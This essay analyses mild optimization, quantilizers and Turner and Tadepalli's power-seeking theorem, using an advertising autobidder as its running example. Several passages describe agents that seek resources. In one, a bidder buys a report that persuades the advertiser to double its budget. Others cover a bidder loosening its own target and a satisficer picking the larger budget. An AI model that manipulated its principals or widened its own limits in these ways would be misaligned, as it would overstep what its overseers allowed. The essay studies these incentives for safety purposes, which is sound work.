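Researchers call the limit on effort "mild optimization". In the example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an AI asked to paint one car pink paints it and stops, rather than going on to perfect the twentieth decimal place of its score. Taylor et al. describe the aim as a system that tries "as hard as necessary but no harder", and they call designing such systems an open problem.

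Programmers already have rough ways to limit how hard a system optimizes. Taylor et al. mention chess programs that search fewer moves ahead so that people can enjoy playing against them, and machine-learning systems whose developers stop training early to prevent overfitting. The trained bidder GAVE is comparably restricted to a limited range of bid multipliers around those in its logs, but it still searches for the highest score within that range.

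*Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer may find it acceptable to turn itself into a maximizer, so satisficing may not keep an agent mild. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer partly to avoid this. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent.

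Suppose managers in the market with one conversion at each whole-dollar price are equally likely to bid any whole-dollar amount from $1 to $20, and the objective ranks any bid that breaks the $10 target last. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of these bids will bid $18 or $19 with equal probability. It buys 18.5 conversions on average, compared with the maximizer's 19.

The quantilizer's advantage appears when the objective leaves something out. If a bid of $19 did $1,000 of uncounted damage, the managers would cause $50 of damage on average, the quantilizer $500 and the maximizer $1,000. Taylor proved that a quantilizer using the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected damage of the ordinary distribution, whatever the uncounted damage is, and the quantilizer in this example reaches that limit.

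MIRI calls quantilizing a formalization of satisficing, but the quantilizer has no threshold for enough conversions. If the market offered two conversions at each price, the same quantilizer would buy 36 or 38. Its designer limited how hard it selects among plans but did not cap the number of conversions it seeks.

Quantilizers might also be a poor fit for advertising. MIRI says they behave badly in repeated games, and a bidder may enter thousands of auctions a day. If it quantilized each bid separately at 10%, a harm that required two particular bids could be 100 times as likely as under ordinary bidding, and one that required three could be 1,000 times. To avoid this, the bidder would have to quantilize plans for the whole campaign, which requires knowing what an ordinary campaign looks like.

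### The argument that its ambition is unbounded

The case that a value maximizer, the usual kind of autobidder, lacks bounded ambition goes as follows:

1. An agent has bounded ambition only if it can reach a state in which it wants no more of its goal.
2. A value maximizer with a limit on average cost is never in such a state while it can still afford another conversion.
3. Its ambition is therefore unbounded, although its reach is limited.

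The conclusion doesn't quite follow as written. With a $10 target and an ample budget, the bidder in the example gets 19 conversions for $190 and can't buy another without exceeding the target. The argument also needs to show that the bidder would still prefer more than 19. It would, because its objective adds up conversions and so ranks 20 above 19. The bidder would therefore take a twentieth conversion if one were available for $10.

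Including the target in the bidder's objective makes little difference to whether its ambition is bounded. If any outcome that violates the target scores minus infinity, a bidder with 19 conversions for $190 would score lower by adding one at $20. But it would score higher by adding one at $10, and higher again by adding another at that price. However many conversions it has, a better outcome exists that still meets the target.

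A finite market raises a different difficulty, because the bidder can run out of conversions to buy. If only 12 are for sale, it buys them all and stops. That doesn't make its ambition bounded, any more than a paperclip maker's ambition is bounded once it has used up all the matter within reach. A state counts as enough only if it remains enough when better options appear, and enlarging the market tests this. The value maximizer fails that test, so on this reading the argument holds for it.

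### When the budget or the market does the stopping

A $55 daily budget stops the day's spending as surely as a ceiling on the bidder's goal would, but it limits the bidder's resources, not its goal. The bidder uses every fall in prices to get more conversions for the same money. The budget also renews, with no total at which the campaign is finished. At Google, an average daily budget of $55 allows up to $1,672 in a monthly billing cycle, and if the advertiser leaves the campaign running, the next month allows as much again.

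Taylor et al. write that many AI systems are mild optimizers simply because they lack resources and capabilities, and that designers will find this harder to rely on as systems improve. An advertising budget is a more reliable limit because better bidding software doesn't increase it, though the software can get more out of the same budget.

Rising prices stop the bidder only by pushing it to the limit set by its target or budget, so they don't replace a ceiling. If the market had an unlimited supply at $9, a bidder with no budget limit would never stop buying.

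Arbital makes the same point more generally. If an agent can always get a better outcome by using slightly more energy, it will use all the energy it can get, however tiny the improvements. The broomstick in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" gains almost nothing from its hundredth bucket, but its objective doesn't count the effort of carrying water. The value maximizer's objective doesn't count the money it spends, either. A profit maximizer's objective does, but its ambition is still unbounded. If it values a conversion at $10, it would buy 20 conversions instead of 10 if the market doubled.

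### What a looser limit would bring

A shadow price measures what an agent gains from a slightly looser limit, so it gives an exact way to distinguish a limit from a limited goal. Because conversions in the example come in whole units, the table uses larger changes. The target starts at $10.

| Bidder | Conversions now | With $55 more budget | With an $11 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer, $55 budget | 10 | 14 | 10 |
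| Constrained maximizer, ample budget | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Quota of ten, $36 budget | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Quota of ten, ample budget | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Target tracker, $55 budget (expected) | 5.5 | 11 | 5 |

Loosening the binding limit always helps the maximizer. It also helps the quota bidder while it has fewer than ten conversions, so a positive shadow price doesn't by itself show unbounded ambition. But once the quota bidder has ten conversions, both its shadow prices are zero and stay there. If both limits kept loosening, the maximizer would keep buying until there were no more conversions to buy.

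A gain of this kind gives an agent a motive to loosen its limits if it can. Suppose a bidder with $55 could spend $10 of it on a report that would persuade the advertiser to double the budget. It would then have $100 left, enough to buy 13 conversions instead of ten. A maximizer would buy the report, while a quota bidder that could already afford its ten conversions would keep the $10.

Taylor et al. cite Steve Omohundro's argument that we should expect highly capable AI systems to pursue resources, because resources help with most objectives. A bidder's main resource is its budget, and the budget's shadow price measures how strong the bidder's incentive is to get more.

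The target tracker may look like a counterexample, since an agent that passes up lower costs might seem to have had enough.

In the table, though, doubling the tracker's budget doubles its conversions. Raising its target from $10 to $11 reduces its expected conversions from 5.5 to 5, while lowering the target to $5.50 would raise them to 10. If the tracker's goal is to get conversions, it would benefit from a tighter target, whereas a maximizer with an ample budget would benefit from a looser one.

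A bidder rewarded only for tracking its target accurately would have bounded ambition. The component of Baidu's bidder that is rewarded for accuracy could, on its own, reach its highest score with a handful of conversions and gain nothing from more. The objection therefore holds for that component, but Baidu combined it with others designed to increase conversions.

### A program that can only bid

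In the standard formulation, the bidder chooses which auctions to win, and its target and budget are inputs that its bids cannot change. The bidder in the example would gain four conversions if its budget doubled, but it has no action that would double the budget.

I think this objection is largely right about what the bidder will do, but it doesn't make the bidder's goal any less open-ended. A chess program that can only move pieces still plays to win. The narrow set of actions does change how much an open-ended goal matters. Arbital similarly allows that a satisficer's optimization can stay mild if fixed, known algorithms carry out every step and the agent builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. The classic bid formula is a single multiplication, which is about that simple.

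Other tools do deal with the limits. *Google Ads Budget Or Bidding Targets For Search Campaigns Experiment* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a trial feature that compares different budgets or targets to find what Google calls "the optimal level of spending". An advertiser may well loosen a limit after seeing the results, and the bidder can then respond quickly. According to Rijo, Google's Tal Akabas said that such changes cause no learning period on steady campaigns. If a platform let one program both place bids and set its own budget, that program could loosen its own limits, which the standard bidder cannot do.

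Whether the bidder would raise its own target depends on whether the target is an external constraint or part of its objective. If its objective is only to maximize conversions and the target is an external constraint, it gains from raising the target to $11, because it can then buy 21 conversions. If its objective scores any average cost above $10 as minus infinity, it would leave the target alone, because raising it would lead to the worst possible score under its current objective. With the target at $10, both versions buy the same 19 conversions, and an advertiser could not tell from their bids which one was running.

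### Satisficers that keep their options open

Bounded ambition might not keep an agent from seeking a larger budget either. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result about power-seeking that covers satisficers as well as maximizers, where power is roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes.

Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. A maximizer chooses death under the two goals where death has a utility of 10 and survives under the other four.

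Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among the options that reach a threshold. The six possible goals assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death and two fruits in different orders. If the threshold is 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both pass. The satisficer always survives under the two goals that give death a utility of 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass, so it dies half the time. Averaged across all six goals, it dies a third of the time, as often as the maximizer.

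This is because the six goals treat the three outcomes alike, so any rule that depends only on their utilities will choose each outcome a third of the time on average, and two of the three require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli generalize this to a larger set of options that contains *n* copies of a smaller set, meaning that *n* ways of swapping outcomes each turn the smaller set into part of the larger. For any starting goal, at least *n* times as many of its rearranged versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They call a decision rule retargetable if rearranging its goal can redirect its choices in this way.

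The theorem also covers quantilizers. It seems to conflict with MIRI's hope that they would be less likely to seize resources because the two assume different starting distributions. Turner and Tadepalli make every option equally likely, while MIRI relies on a distribution in which seizing resources is very unusual. Without such a distribution, choosing at random from the top few per cent adds little protection.

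The results for satisficers and quantilizers assume a finite set of options, a larger set that contains copies of a smaller one, and a goal that can be rearranged freely. They also give every rearrangement equal weight, whereas designers choose goals for a purpose. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world.

A bidder easily meets the first assumption, since bids come in whole cents and a campaign enters a finite number of auctions. It fits the assumption about goals much less well. The shoe retailer can set its bidder to count repair bookings instead of boot sales, which shifts spending from searches for "leather boots" to searches for "boot repairs". But no setting makes the bidder rank zero conversions above 19, or eight above both zero and 19. Changing the target or budget changes a limit, but the bidder still ranks more conversions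 above fewer.

Even the permitted changes affect only which ads the bidder buys. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less concerning, and also less useful, if someone can redirect its actions but not the final outcomes it aims for. A simple bid formula is close to that kind of agent. A trained bidder that plans over a whole day is less close, but it still plans only for outcomes within the campaign.

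The choice between dying and surviving has no real counterpart in bidding, because the bidder can't choose its budget or stop the advertiser from pausing the campaign. Unspent money is the closest thing it has to power. A bidder with half its budget left at noon can still choose among many plans for the afternoon, which it couldn't do if it had spent everything. Holding money back is an ordinary part of pacing a campaign, and it gives the bidder no more than the advertiser already provided.

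The counting argument would apply more directly if the bidder could choose its own budget. Suppose a satisficer needs at least ten conversions at an average of $10 or less, and can choose a budget of $55 or $110 and any whole-dollar bid the budget can cover. Only a $10 bid is good enough with the $55 budget, while any bid from $10 to $14 is good enough with the $110 budget. If the satisficer picked at random among these six plans, it would take the larger budget five times in six, even though $55 would be enough.
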